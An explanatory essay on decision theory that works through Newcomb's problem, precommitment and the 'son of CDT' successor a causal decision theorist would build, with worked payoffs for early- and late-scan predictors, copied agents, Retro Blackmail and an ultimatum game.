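# Son of X: why a decision theory is hard to judge by the successor it would build

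## Newcomb's problem and the value of precommitment

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among acts, given what an agent believes and how much it values each possible outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, and an agent that follows one of them would in some cases turn itself, if it could, into an agent that follows a different one. The standard example is causal decision theory (CDT), the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT takes two boxes and usually leaves with a thousand dollars, while agents that take one box usually leave with a million. If warned early enough, the follower of CDT would pay a large sum to become an agent that takes one box. The agent it would become is usually called "son of CDT", and more generally, "son of X" is the agent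 that a follower of theory X would turn itself into if free to choose. Decision theorists disagree about whether any of this counts against CDT and whether the successor deserves study in its own right.

### The problem and the standard answers

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or box B alone. Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast its choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has now gone away, and the agent knows all of this. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky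 and Soares, 2017), her past forecasts were right 99% of the time.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick was interested in a clash between two principles that seem equally safe. The first, dominance, is to choose an act if it does better than its rival in every possible state of the world. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, so dominance favours two boxes. The second is to maximise expected utility, which, calculated in the most familiar way, is much higher for taking one box.

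To calculate expected utility, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act, and adds up the results. The trouble lies in the words "if the agent performs the act", which have more than one reading. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news. Its followers read the phrase as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given the information that the agent performs the act:

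EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is the utility of an outcome. Suppose for simplicity that utility is the same thing as dollars. Learning that one has taken a single box is strong evidence that the million is there, so with a 99% accurate predictor the figures are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

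A follower of EDT therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the first figure as $999,000 at one point, which seems to be a slip, since their own probabilities yield $990,000.) But an agent that is already certain it will take both boxes assigns probability zero to taking one, so it cannot work out what would follow from taking one.

Followers of CDT read "if the agent performs the act" causally:

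EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It distinguishes making something happen from learning that it happened. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (Soares 2014) describes the procedure step by step. The agent starts with a model of what causes what and finds the part that represents its own act. It sets that part to a fixed act, whatever would normally influence it, and calculates the expected payoff. It repeats this for every other available act and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. Only things causally downstream of the act change between calculations. Some older formulations of CDT don't use causal graphs, and one relies instead on the probability of statements such as "if the agent were to take one box, the box would be full", but these formulations give the same verdict here.

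The contents of box B are not downstream of the choice. Let p be the probability that the box is full. Then:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The second figure is larger by exactly $1,000 whatever p is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes without needing to estimate p. It probably has an estimate anyway, since an agent that knows how it decides and how good the predictor is should put p at about 0.01, which makes the two figures $10,000 and $11,000. It expects box B to be empty and still takes both boxes, because taking only box B would leave it $1,000 worse off.

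Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of rules that includes timeless and functional decision theory. Followers of LDT choose as if they were setting the output of their decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts it. An accurate prediction varies with that output, so a follower of LDT compares the same expected payoffs as a follower of EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and takes one box.

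### Choosing before the scan

So far the agent has come to the problem too late to influence the forecast. Suppose instead that it learns at 7am that the predictor will scan it at 8am to gather her information, and that it will face the boxes at 9am. Suppose also that at 7am the agent can make a resolution it cannot break. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines people who have evolved this ability in order to keep to their diets. Such a resolution is a precommitment, a step taken now that fixes a later choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that someone who binds himself to take one box in effect turns his future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making any decision.

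The CDT calculation now gives a very different result because the resolution causally affects the scan. If the agent resolves to take one box, the predictor will examine an agent that is going to take one box, and there is a 99% chance that she will fill box B as a result. If the agent makes no resolution, the predictor will examine an agent that is going to take both.

Resolve to take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

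Remain a two-boxer: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The difference is $979,000, so the agent would pay up to that amount for the resolution. A follower of EDT uses the same numbers at 9am. The numbers match because CDT and EDT diverge only where an act is correlated with something it does not cause, and at 7am the resolution does cause the prediction. A follower of EDT or LDT would pay nothing for the resolution in this problem, because it will take one box anyway.

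The result holds even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If her accuracy is q, the resolution is worth $2,000,000 × q − $1,001,000 to a follower of CDT, which is positive for any q above 0.5005. With a predictor who is right only 60% of the time, it is still worth $199,000. Objecting to Newcomb's problem because nobody could forecast choices with 99% accuracy therefore does little to remove the incentive to precommit.

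Convinced two-boxers accept that precommitment is valuable. Schwarz thinks taking both boxes is clearly right, but he also calls it "uncontroversial" that anyone able to commit to one box before the prediction should do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though the act itself is irrational.

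### Why the later choice does not change

Causal theorists say that an agent who wants one box at 7am and two at 9am doesn't contradict itself, because it is choosing between different things at the two times. Yudkowsky, who goes on to argue against CDT, sets out this answer fairly. Resolving at 7am to take one box makes the agent leave $1,000 behind, but it also makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in box B. Leaving box A behind at 9am gives up the $1,000 without changing what is in box B.

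The agent's preferences about outcomes have not changed either. At both 7am and 9am, it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. Ulysses, by contrast, had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. The CDT agent binds itself in order to influence the predictor.

Still, the later self would undo the arrangement if it could. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the example of an agent that pays an assistant, before the predictor arrives, to stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. If the agent unexpectedly gets a chance afterwards to pay $100 to send the assistant away, it accepts. On the figures above, it would pay up to $979,000 at 7am to restrict its later choice and up to $1,000 at 9am to remove the restriction. Critics call such an agent dynamically inconsistent,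 meaning that its earlier and later selves disagree about what the later self should do. They count this against CDT even if each choice makes sense by itself.

The philosopher James Joyce defends the combination with a dialogue, quoted by Arbital, between Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type to refuse. Rachel says she does, but denies that this implies anything about what she ought to have done. She is, Joyce writes, "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice." Irene could get a million dollars and Rachel could not, and by the time Rachel chooses, she can't change that. This seems a good reply about the moment of choice. But at 7am Rachel can still get Irene's options by committing to refuse the extra $1,000, and by her own theory she should.

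The smoking lesion problem suggests that a follower of CDT who precommits is not adopting EDT, because she accepts a commitment only for what it causes. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries gives people both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. A follower of EDT, on the usual reading, refrains because smoking is evidence of the cancer, while a follower of CDT smokes because it doesn't cause the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one to refuse to smoke, each taking effect early. She would eagerly accept the first, which greatly improves her chance of a million dollars. She would turn down the second, since a promise not to smoke has no effect on the lesion and deprives her of the pleasure of smoking.

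### From a resolution to a successor

A resolution to take one box settles one act in one problem. An agent with several such problems ahead of it would need a resolution for each and would have to foresee each one. An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure can do better by fixing all of its later choices at once, including those in situations it has not foreseen. Such self-modification is the fully general form of precommitment. Overwriting its own code is equivalent here to building a second machine, handing over control and shutting itself down. In both cases one agent chooses the agent that will act from then on, and a CDT agent makes that choice as it makes any other, by comparing causal effects. Arbital's *Son of CDT* states that a CDT agent that can write the code for a new agent, and expects the new agent to face Newcomb's problem, will write a son of CDT.

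The incentive also arises without a predictor. Soares describes a game in which two players each decide whether to give the other a token. If both give, each gets $200, and if both keep, each gets $100. If only one gives, the keeper gets $300 and the giver gets nothing. A CDT agent keeps its token even against an exact copy of itself, because its choice does not cause the copy's. The copy is bound to do the same, so each gets $100. If the agent could rewrite itself before being copied, it would become an agent that gives its token to its copies, because the rewrite would cause both players to give and each to receive $200.

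Soares argues that cases like these are the norm, and that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. How soon presumably depends on what the agent expects to encounter. An agent that was sure it would never face a predictor or a copy of itself would not expect the gains that self-modification brings in these examples.

If followers of CDT would turn themselves into agents of another kind, one could set CDT aside and reason about those agents instead. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, objected in 2016 that thinking about the "son of" any theory X is unsatisfying, for two reasons. He called it "very opaque", because one has to work out what a follower of X would turn itself into, and then what the resulting agent, which one probably understands much less well, would do. He also called it "unmotivated",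 because anyone with a good reason to like the successor would probably have given it its own name, and there are probably fewer philosophical reasons to like son of X than to like X. Testing the first complaint requires working out what the successors of particular theories do. The second depends on which arguments for a theory are also arguments for the agent it would build.

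## What "son of X" means, and the successor that causal decision theory builds

The phrase "the agent that a follower of X would turn itself into" doesn't specify when the agent gets the chance to change, what it could change into, or what it expects to face afterwards. Different answers to any of these can produce different successors, so we need a fuller definition to work out what son of CDT does.

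### The definition

Suppose that an agent follows theory X and that at time t it can install any program from a menu D. A program here is anything that takes in the agent's observations and returns an act. The successor is the program whose installation X rates most highly:

Son of X = the program d in D with the highest V_X(install d at t), given the agent's beliefs at t

V_X is the value that X gives to an act. If X is CDT, V_X is causal expected utility, calculated as before but with "install program d" in place of "take one box". The definition requires no standard of judgement other than X. The parent judges programs by its own preferences, so it would install one with different goals only if it expected that program to serve the parent's goals better. The menu of programs should include X, since keeping X might be the agent's best option.

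So the successor depends on the theory, the time, the beliefs and the menu, although only the theory appears in the name "son of CDT". The time matters because CDT counts only what an installation can still affect. An agent that gets its chance to install a successor at 8:30am, half an hour after the predictor's scan, has nothing to gain in that problem from becoming a one-boxer. The beliefs matter because the parent picks a program for the situations it expects. If two programs differ only in a situation to which the parent assigns zero probability, V_X is the same for both, and the definition doesn't determine which of them it picks. The menu matters in a less obvious way, which is easier to see with figures.

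Most discussions assume a parent agent that can write any program and work out what each would do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, grant that such an agent is impractical, since CDT assumes total knowledge of the world and evaluates every possible action. They use it to find out what a practical system would be approximating if it approximated causal reasoning.

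### Scans before and after 7am

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at 7am wants its 9am self to take one box if the predictor scans it at 8am. Arbital compares this with a case where the predictor scanned the agent at 6am, before it could rewrite itself. In that case the agent wants its 9am self to take both boxes.

The predictor forecasts the right program's behavior equally accurately in both cases, so the difference does not lie in how much she knows. In Arbital's example, she can work out from the 6am scan that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am, what it will become, and what the new program will do with the boxes. She may even wait until 9am to make her forecast, whichever scan she uses.

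The difference arises because a CDT agent, when it compares acts, varies only their effects. An 8am scan depends on which program the agent installs, so when the agent imagines installing a different one, the scan, the forecast and the contents of the box all change. The 6am scan is already over, so it stays the same whichever program the agent imagines installing. The predictor works only from that scan, so her forecast stays the same too.

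A causal graph can show the same point. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) models Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. This arrow is appropriate if, for example, the predictor can measure eye movements, body language or neural activity, all of which the agent's decision theory could affect. The arrow starts at the newly installed program if the scan is at 8am, but at the theory the agent had at 6am if the scan is at 6am, and nothing the agent does at 7am changes that.

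### An agent with one problem of each kind

Suppose the agent knows at 7am that it will face two Newcomb problems later in the day, each with the usual $1,000 and a possible $1,000,000. The predictor uses a 6am scan of the agent in the early-scan problem and an 8am scan in the late-scan problem. To keep the figures simple, suppose she is never wrong.

Let p be the agent's credence at 7am that the opaque box in the early-scan problem is full, or will be. According to CDT, p is the same whatever the agent installs. In the late-scan problem, the installation determines whether the box is full. It is full if the program will take a single box there, and empty otherwise. A program could follow any of four policies across these two problems. The last column gives what an agent with each policy would actually receive if the predictor had foreseen that policy.

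| Policy of the installed program | Early-scan problem, valued by CDT | Late-scan problem, valued by CDT | CDT's total | Actual winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box in both | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Two boxes early, one box late | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box early, two boxes late | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
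| Two boxes in both | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $2,000 | $2,000 |

The parent installs the program that takes two boxes in the early problem and one in the late problem. Whatever p is, that program beats one-boxing in both problems by $1,000 and two-boxing in both by $999,000. The agent collects $1,001,000, while an agent that takes one box in both problems collects $2,000,000.

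A parent that understands its situation can work out that p is zero, because it knows which program it will install and that the predictor has foreseen this. CDT then values the chosen program at $1,001,000, which is what that program earns. CDT's values for two of the other programs are $1,000,000 too low compared with the last column. The strangest result is that taking two boxes early and one late earns as much as the reverse, yet CDT values the two policies $1,000,000 apart.

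This need not trouble a causal theorist. The last column compares agents whom the predictor treated differently at the outset, and this parent was always going to find an empty box in the early-scan problem. With that box empty, no one could get more than $1,001,000 from the two problems. Rachel makes the same reply about a single choice, and it is equally good here. In her case, though, the causal theorist could add that she should have committed herself while she had the chance. The agent in the early-scan problem never had that chance, because it could not rewrite itself until an hour after the scan.

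Arbital makes a different complaint, that CDT can wrongly estimate the result of the act an agent actually performs, which is the only one of the agent's "what if" estimates that can be checked against the world. Suppose the agent knows that two thirds of people take one box and, before considering its own decision, sets p at two thirds. It will value the successor it installs at about $1,668,000, but by the end of the day it will have about $667,000 less than that. The error doesn't change which program it installs, because p appears in every row and cancels when the programs are compared.

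*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses the Newcomb insurance problem, a variant in which the agent also bets on whether the predictor was right. If the agent tentatively decides to take one box, it comes to think it probably will. It then expects to do better by taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong, so it has reason to change its mind. In problems like this, "the agent's beliefs at t" can shift while the agent deliberates, but the definition of the successor needs a settled set of beliefs.

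Often the successor will not know when the predictor gathered her information. Let r be the parent's credence that a scan of unknown date came after 7am. For a problem of that kind, CDT's reckoning at 7am is:

One box: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: $1,000 + (1 − r) × p × $1,000,000

Taking one box is better whenever r is above 0.001, so the parent will want its successor to take both boxes only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the scan came before 7am. With these stakes, an observer might see the successor take one box many times before seeing it take both.

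### The general rule

Arbital's general description of son of CDT is "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". The successor chooses as LDT would when others predict its behavior using information about its code that they gained after 7am, but treats their predictions as fixed when they rely on information from before then.

Parfit's Hitchhiker shows what the LDT half of the rule involves. An agent is dying in the desert when a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers it a lift into town for $1,000, payable on arrival, though nobody can enforce the promise. A follower of CDT would refuse to pay once it reached town, so the driver sees that it is lying and leaves it behind. But suppose the agent can rewrite itself at 7am, before the driver studies its face at 8am. If it values its life at $1,000,000, a program that pays is worth $999,000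 to it and a program that refuses is worth nothing, so it installs the one that pays. In town the successor hands over the money, although it knows it is already safe. According to Arbital, a follower of EDT would keep the $1,000, because it already knows that it has been rescued and refusing would only be evidence that the driver had made a mistake. So a CDT agent that expects such drivers wants a successor that, unlike a follower of EDT, carries out the best policy even after an observation that seems to remove the reason for it.

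The rule gives a more surprising result when the other party is a copy. The token game that Soares describes is a prisoner's dilemma, in which giving the token counts as cooperating and keeping it as defecting. The successor cooperates with a copy of the agent made after 7am but defects against one made at 6am. Arbital points out that the 6am copy also rewrites itself when it can, and arrives at an identical decision theory. Each program can tell that the other is identical, yet both defect and get $100 each, because each parent regarded the other's modification as something it could not affect.

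Soares and Fallenstein reach the same agent by considering one game at several times. A CDT agent can modify itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, both copies can modify themselves at time 3, and they play the game at time 4. At time 1, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. If the agent doesn't change then, CDT doesn't recommend the change at time 3, because one copy's modification has no effect on the other's. The agent wants the same things at both times, but it calculates the effects of its acts from the present, and by time 3 the copying is in the past.

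Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of constructing counterfactuals, the imagined situations in which it acts differently. A CDT agent's target changes over time, and CDT recommends stopping the change. So at time t the agent turns itself into one that will, from then on, do what would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t. The new agent does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t but still does badly in those that began earlier. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a serious weakness, because anyone who has the agent's original source code can set up a problem that began in its past.

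Soares and Fallenstein give a single calculation that produces both halves of Arbital's rule, which reads like two decision theories with a switch between them. The calculation sets the program installed at t, holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on that program, and lets everything else follow. Later scans and copies change with the program, so the successor behaves like a follower of LDT towards them, while earlier scans and copies stay fixed.

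Arbital's wording can mislead because it uses clock time as a stand-in for causation. Suppose an engineer makes a backup of the agent at 6am and uses it to build a copy at 10am. The parent's calculation favours a successor that defects against this copy, even though the copy is built after 7am, because the 7am installation had no influence on the backup. More exactly, according to Arbital's page on son of CDT, the successor acts as if it controls only those things that are both correlated with its acts and causally downstream of its creation. This places it between CDT and updateless decision theory (UDT), the rule of choosing the policy that is best as judged before any observation. An agent that follows UDT chooses as if it controlled everything logically correlated with its acts, whenever the correlation arose.

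### Whether CDT would install LDT outright

Some readers of Arbital's account have rejected its rule. They reason that a CDT agent picks whichever option it judges will cause the best results. Suppose it can keep control, hand over to the successor that Arbital describes, or hand over to a full follower of LDT. The follower of LDT would take one box in early-scan problems as well as late-scan ones, and would earn more money. A CDT agent can understand both theories and see which one earns more, so these readers conclude that it should install LDT.

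The objection goes wrong by letting p depend on which program the agent installs. A follower of LDT earns $2,000,000 and the chosen successor $1,001,000, and LDT's whole advantage comes from the full box in the early-scan problem. These figures take p to be 1 if the agent installs LDT and 0 if it installs the successor. But the predictor finished her scan at 6am, so in CDT's calculation nothing that happens at 7am can change p. With p the same for both options, LDT earns $1,000 less than the successor.

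When pressed on this point, a defender of the objection admitted he had assumed that creating a successor would force the predictor to update her forecast and put the million in the box. A predictor could do that by scanning the agent again after 7am and changing the contents of the box to match, but then her forecast would depend on the installation, which makes this a late-scan problem. Arbital's successor takes one box there too, so LDT still has no advantage.

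A CDT agent can accept that followers of LDT end up richer and still decline to become one. Similarly, in the smoking lesion problem, it can accept that non-smokers live longer and still decline to make a binding promise not to smoke. The 6am scan is like the lesion because both are correlated with what the agent will do, and no promise made now can change either.

In an early-scan problem, committing to take one box and building something that takes one box have the same causal effects, so CDT must evaluate them the same way. We therefore can't save the objection by saying that a CDT agent would never commit itself to taking one box but might still build something that does.

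The objection is partly right, depending on which programs the agent can choose from. Suppose the 7am agent can only keep following CDT or switch fully to LDT. If it keeps following CDT, it will take two boxes in both problems, which it values at $1,000,000 × p + $2,000. It values switching to LDT at $998,000 more, so it switches. If the predictor knew at 6am that these would be the only two options, she foresaw the switch and filled the early-scan box, and the agent collects $2,000,000. Adding a third program, which takes two boxes in the early-scan problem and one in the late-scan problem, would cost the agent $999,000, because it would choose that program and the predictor would have left the early-scan box empty.

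The parent's preference is also slight in this example. If the program that distinguishes early scans from late ones cost $1,001 more to write than plain LDT, the parent would install plain LDT. Arbital's rule assumes that the parent can choose any program without such costs, and that other parties respond only to how a program behaves. An agent that expected some powerful party to reward or punish particular programs regardless of their behavior might install something else.

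### Whether the successor would replace itself again

If a CDT agent has good reason to replace itself, its successor might too, and "son of CDT" would then describe only a passing stage. According to Arbital, this does not happen. The successor treats the instant when the CDT agent wrote the successor's code as a "moment of magical significance", and any further agents it creates will do the same. If the CDT agent wrote the code at 7am and the successor builds another agent at noon, that agent will still care whether a predictor's knowledge of it is causally downstream of 7am.

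Suppose a predictor scans the successor at 10am and will present the boxes at 2pm. At noon the successor can write a new program. A follower of CDT in its place would treat the 10am scan as fixed and want the new program to take both boxes. But the successor still calculates from the standpoint of 7am, from which the scan depends on what the parent installs, so the new program should take one box. The table compares three programs, all facing boxes at 2pm.

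| Time of scan | Program a CDT agent writes at 7am | Program its successor writes at noon | Program a CDT agent writes at noon, having made no earlier change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6am | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| 10am | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| 1pm | One box | One box | One box |

Taking the successor a second time therefore changes nothing, but waiting until noon to take the first one does change the result. A CDT agent that expects such scans loses $999,000 for every scan that happens while it waits, because it gets a thousand dollars instead of a million.

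A general argument supports this stability. Let d be the program that the parent rates highest at 7am, and suppose that at noon d could replace itself with another program, e. The instruction "run d until noon and then run e" is itself a program. If it was among the parent's options at 7am, the parent rated it no higher than d, so changing from d to e at noon is no improvement by the 7am standard. The program d has no other standard to apply, because the parent was already choosing whether d would rewrite itself at noon when it installed d. The argument does allow d to rewrite itself into something equally good. Such a change could serve no purpose, or it could make the program shorter without altering what it does.

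This argument assumes three things. First, the menu includes programs that change course later. A parent that could only fix its answers to particular problems, and still followed CDT on everything else, would have the usual reasons to modify itself again as new predictors came along. Second, the parent gave some probability to whatever the successor goes on to meet. New evidence alone is not a problem, since a program already specifies what to do after each observation, but the parent had no reason to prefer one response to another in situations it gave zero probability. Third, the parent could work out which program was best. If it ran out of time, it might sensibly install a program that keeps searching for improvements, and that program could replace itself repeatedly.

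The agent would judge even those improvements by its 7am standard, so they would not bring it any closer to LDT in early-scan problems. The original installation did not affect the 6am scan, and the passage of time does not change that. No matter how often or how late the successor rewrites itself, it will take both boxes from a predictor who relies on that scan, and she will have left one of them empty.

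## Predictions made before the modification

In the early-scan version of Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent's successor misses out on a million dollars, but nobody else gains by it. In other problems, someone with old information about the agent can profit from what the successor will do. The amount the successor could lose depends on who has such information and how they use it.

### A copy made too early

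In the copied-agent game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent can modify itself before the copying, at time 1, or after it, at time 3. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

At time 1 the agent expects 2 from becoming a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change, and 1 from staying as it is. It would give up to 1 unit of payoff to make the change. By time 3 the copy already exists. Let p be the agent's credence that the copy will cooperate. Then:

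Become a cooperator: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Remain a defector: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

The agent would now pay up to 1 unit to avoid the change it would have paid for earlier. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and get 1 unit each.

Soares and Fallenstein describe this drift in the agent's optimization target. The agent's preferences stay the same, but over time it holds more of the world fixed. A successor installed at time 3 keeps the target as it stood then, which already treats the copy as fixed.

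*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a version with larger stakes. Two identical programs, far apart and receiving identical inputs, can each either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand. If one writes a message on its whiteboard, the same message appears on the other's. An agent that uses CDT and is 99% sure its twin will keep the thousand calculates that sending the million is worth $10,000 and keeping the thousand is worth $11,000. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong figure, since an agent that sends the million is certain to receive a million.

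In a comment on the essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of CDT agents as not caring about anything outside their causal future. On this view, they gradually lose parts of their values, and building a successor prevents further losses but doesn't restore what they have already lost. This explains why a CDT agent won't trade anything for its copy's cooperation once the copying is over, though the comparison isn't exact, because the agent would still be glad to learn that its copy had cooperated.

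This matters even if the copy is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who takes the same action as the agent 90% of the time. Against such opponents, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors average 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperators do better whenever the chance of a match is above 75%. But the successor still defects if the resemblance dates from before the modification.

### Retro Blackmail

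Soares and Fallenstein use a second example, Retro Blackmail, to show how someone could deliberately exploit the successor. A researcher, known for his honesty and his skill at predicting programs, has the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent. He also has a virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each. Once he deploys it, the agent can stop the damage only by paying him $100 million.

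The researcher gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so even if he were indifferent to risk, he would deploy the virus only if he thought the agent was more than 60% likely to pay. He is cautious and wants to be confident that it will. The agent knows all of this and has a chance to modify itself before he decides. He knows about that chance too, so he has to work out from the agent's original code whether and how it will modify itself.

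Suppose the modification on offer is a patch that makes the agent refuse all such demands. Without the patch, the agent will pay if he deploys the virus, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Its possible losses are:

| | Researcher deploys the virus | Researcher does not deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | $150 million | $0 |
| Agent does not install the patch | $100 million | $0 |

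The researcher works from the original code, and nothing the agent installs now can alter that code. Let q be the agent's credence that he will deploy the virus. In CDT's calculation, q is the same with or without the patch:

Install the patch: expected loss of 150q million dollars

Leave it out: expected loss of 100q million dollars

By CDT's calculation, the patch therefore costs the agent 50q million dollars, and the agent would pay up to that amount to avoid it. If q is zero, the agent is indifferent, so there is no value of q for which CDT recommends the patch.

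An agent that understands its situation should put q close to 1, because it knows that its original program leads it to turn down the patch and pay, and that the researcher can see this. Soares and Fallenstein note that if the agent is certain its simulated copy would avoid the patch, it would be willing to pay $49 million to avoid it too. That is just below the limit of $50 million at q = 1. The agent then pays the researcher another $100 million, for a total loss of $149 million, which it counts as $1 million better than being patched. An agent whose original program led it to accept the patch would have lost nothing, because the researcher would have foreseen its refusal to pay and not released the virus.

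The same patch is valuable if the researcher is going to read the modified version of the agent's code. Installing it prevents the blackmail, so a CDT agent that would otherwise have to pay $100 million would pay up to that amount for it. The patch's value depends on which version of the code he reads, not on when he gets it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent would decline the patch even before the theft if the researcher is going to steal the original version. For the same reason, the 7am agent wanted its successor to take both boxes from a predictor with a 6am scan.

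They illustrate the reasoning with two imagined monologues. In the CDT version, the agent treats the instance of itself that the researcher examines as a separate decision-maker. If that instance would accept the patch, there will be no blackmail and the agent doesn't need the patch. If it wouldn't, blackmail is coming and the agent should stay free to pay. In the version they prefer, the agent notes that the instance faces the same question and will answer it the same way, so accepting the patch means the researcher finds an agent that refuses to pay. Both sides can agree that the CDT agent pays, even if they disagree about whether the loss counts against CDT as a theory of rationality.

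### An ultimatum from a follower of LDT

Yudkowsky makes the broader claim that a follower of LDT could take nearly all the gains from dealing with a CDT agent or with anything the CDT agent builds. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. According to Yudkowsky, a follower of LDT in the second role can predictably refuse any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent in the first role foresees this, offers $9.99 and keeps a cent.

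Building a tougher successor, one that never offers more than $5, doesn't help the CDT agent if the LDT agent has already predicted what it would build and fixed its demand accordingly. The CDT agent then calculates that the demand will be the same whatever it installs. A program that offers $9.99 earns a cent and a program that offers $5 earns nothing, so the CDT agent installs the first, as the LDT agent predicted. Any later descendants inherit the same way of calculating and also earn a cent.

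This argument assumes that the LDT agent settled its demand first, or at least without regard to what the CDT agent installs. If the LDT agent instead reads the new program and then does the best it can, the CDT agent would install a program that always offers exactly one cent. The LDT agent would accept the cent rather than get nothing, and the successor would keep $9.99. Either player can take almost everything if the other treats that player's policy as fixed. Yudkowsky answers that a CDT agent predicts that the LDT agent will ignore any attempt to become unexploitable, but this restates the assumption that the demand does not depend on the attempt.

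The successor would also need to be very sure about the order of events. Let s be the parent's credence that the demand is fixed regardless of what the parent installs, and suppose that otherwise the LDT agent will read the installed program and choose its best response to it.

Install a program that always gives in: $0.01

Install a program that offers only a cent: (1 − s) × $9.99

Giving in is better only if s is above about 99.9%. A parent that could write any program would do even better by writing one that gives in to demands fixed beforehand and holds out against all others. When that program can't tell which kind of demand it faces, it will usually hold out, and if the demand was fixed beforehand, both players get nothing. So an LDT agent that wants its $9.99 must make sure the successor knows the agent's demand came first.

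Critics have also asked how the LDT agent would recognise a descendant. A CDT agent's acts influence which agents exist later, and an LDT agent that made harsh demands of every agent influenced in this way would be making them of almost everyone. Yudkowsky replied that son of CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents should reliably build, and that it is as easy to exploit as CDT. This reply seems reasonable, since the LDT agent needs to predict how a program will respond and doesn't need to trace its ancestry. The same reasoning applies to the suggestion that the successor could hide its origins. Hiding them would help only against an LDT agent whose demand depends on what it learns after the modification.

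The LDT agent's behavior is uncertain, though. Soares and Fallenstein, who favour this family of theories, concede that there was no satisfactory formal account of what "would" happen if an algorithm gave a different output. The claim that an LDT agent would demand $9.99, and keep to it, rests on informal reasoning about a theory whose details are unsettled. The copied-agent game and Retro Blackmail are firmer evidence of what the successor loses, because the other party's behavior is part of the set-up in each.

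### How much an early handover helps

Defenders of CDT sometimes reply that these losses are temporary, because a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will turn itself into a better agent almost at once, and its earlier losses will hardly matter.

This is a good reply about information that others gather while the original is running, since an agent that modifies itself quickly leaves them little time to gather it. But the original program can exist before it runs, so whoever wrote it could have studied it beforehand, and the agent cannot act early enough to influence what they learned. Soares and Fallenstein's claim about Retro Blackmail covers a calculation constructed at any time from the agent's inception onward.

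Losses from old information continue after the successor takes over, because the successor also gives in to the researcher years later if he still has the original code. Suppose the successor faces N Newcomb problems with the usual stakes and a perfect predictor, who relies on information from before the modification in a fraction f of them. It loses $999,000 × f × N compared with a follower of LDT. Handing over promptly may reduce f, but f stays above zero as long as anyone uses the old information.

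A reader of Carlsmith's essay tells a more hopeful story. Alice and Bob, who are firmly committed to CDT, hear about Newcomb's problem and immediately precommit to taking one box in case they ever face it. They then see that precommitting for the whole class of similar problems would be more useful. After some mathematics, they arrive at a strategy much like LDT without ever having doubted CDT. Another reader replies that Alice and Bob would still take both boxes if the predictor had made her prediction before this conversation, even if she had foreseen how it would end. That is correct if they choose their strategy by CDT throughout.

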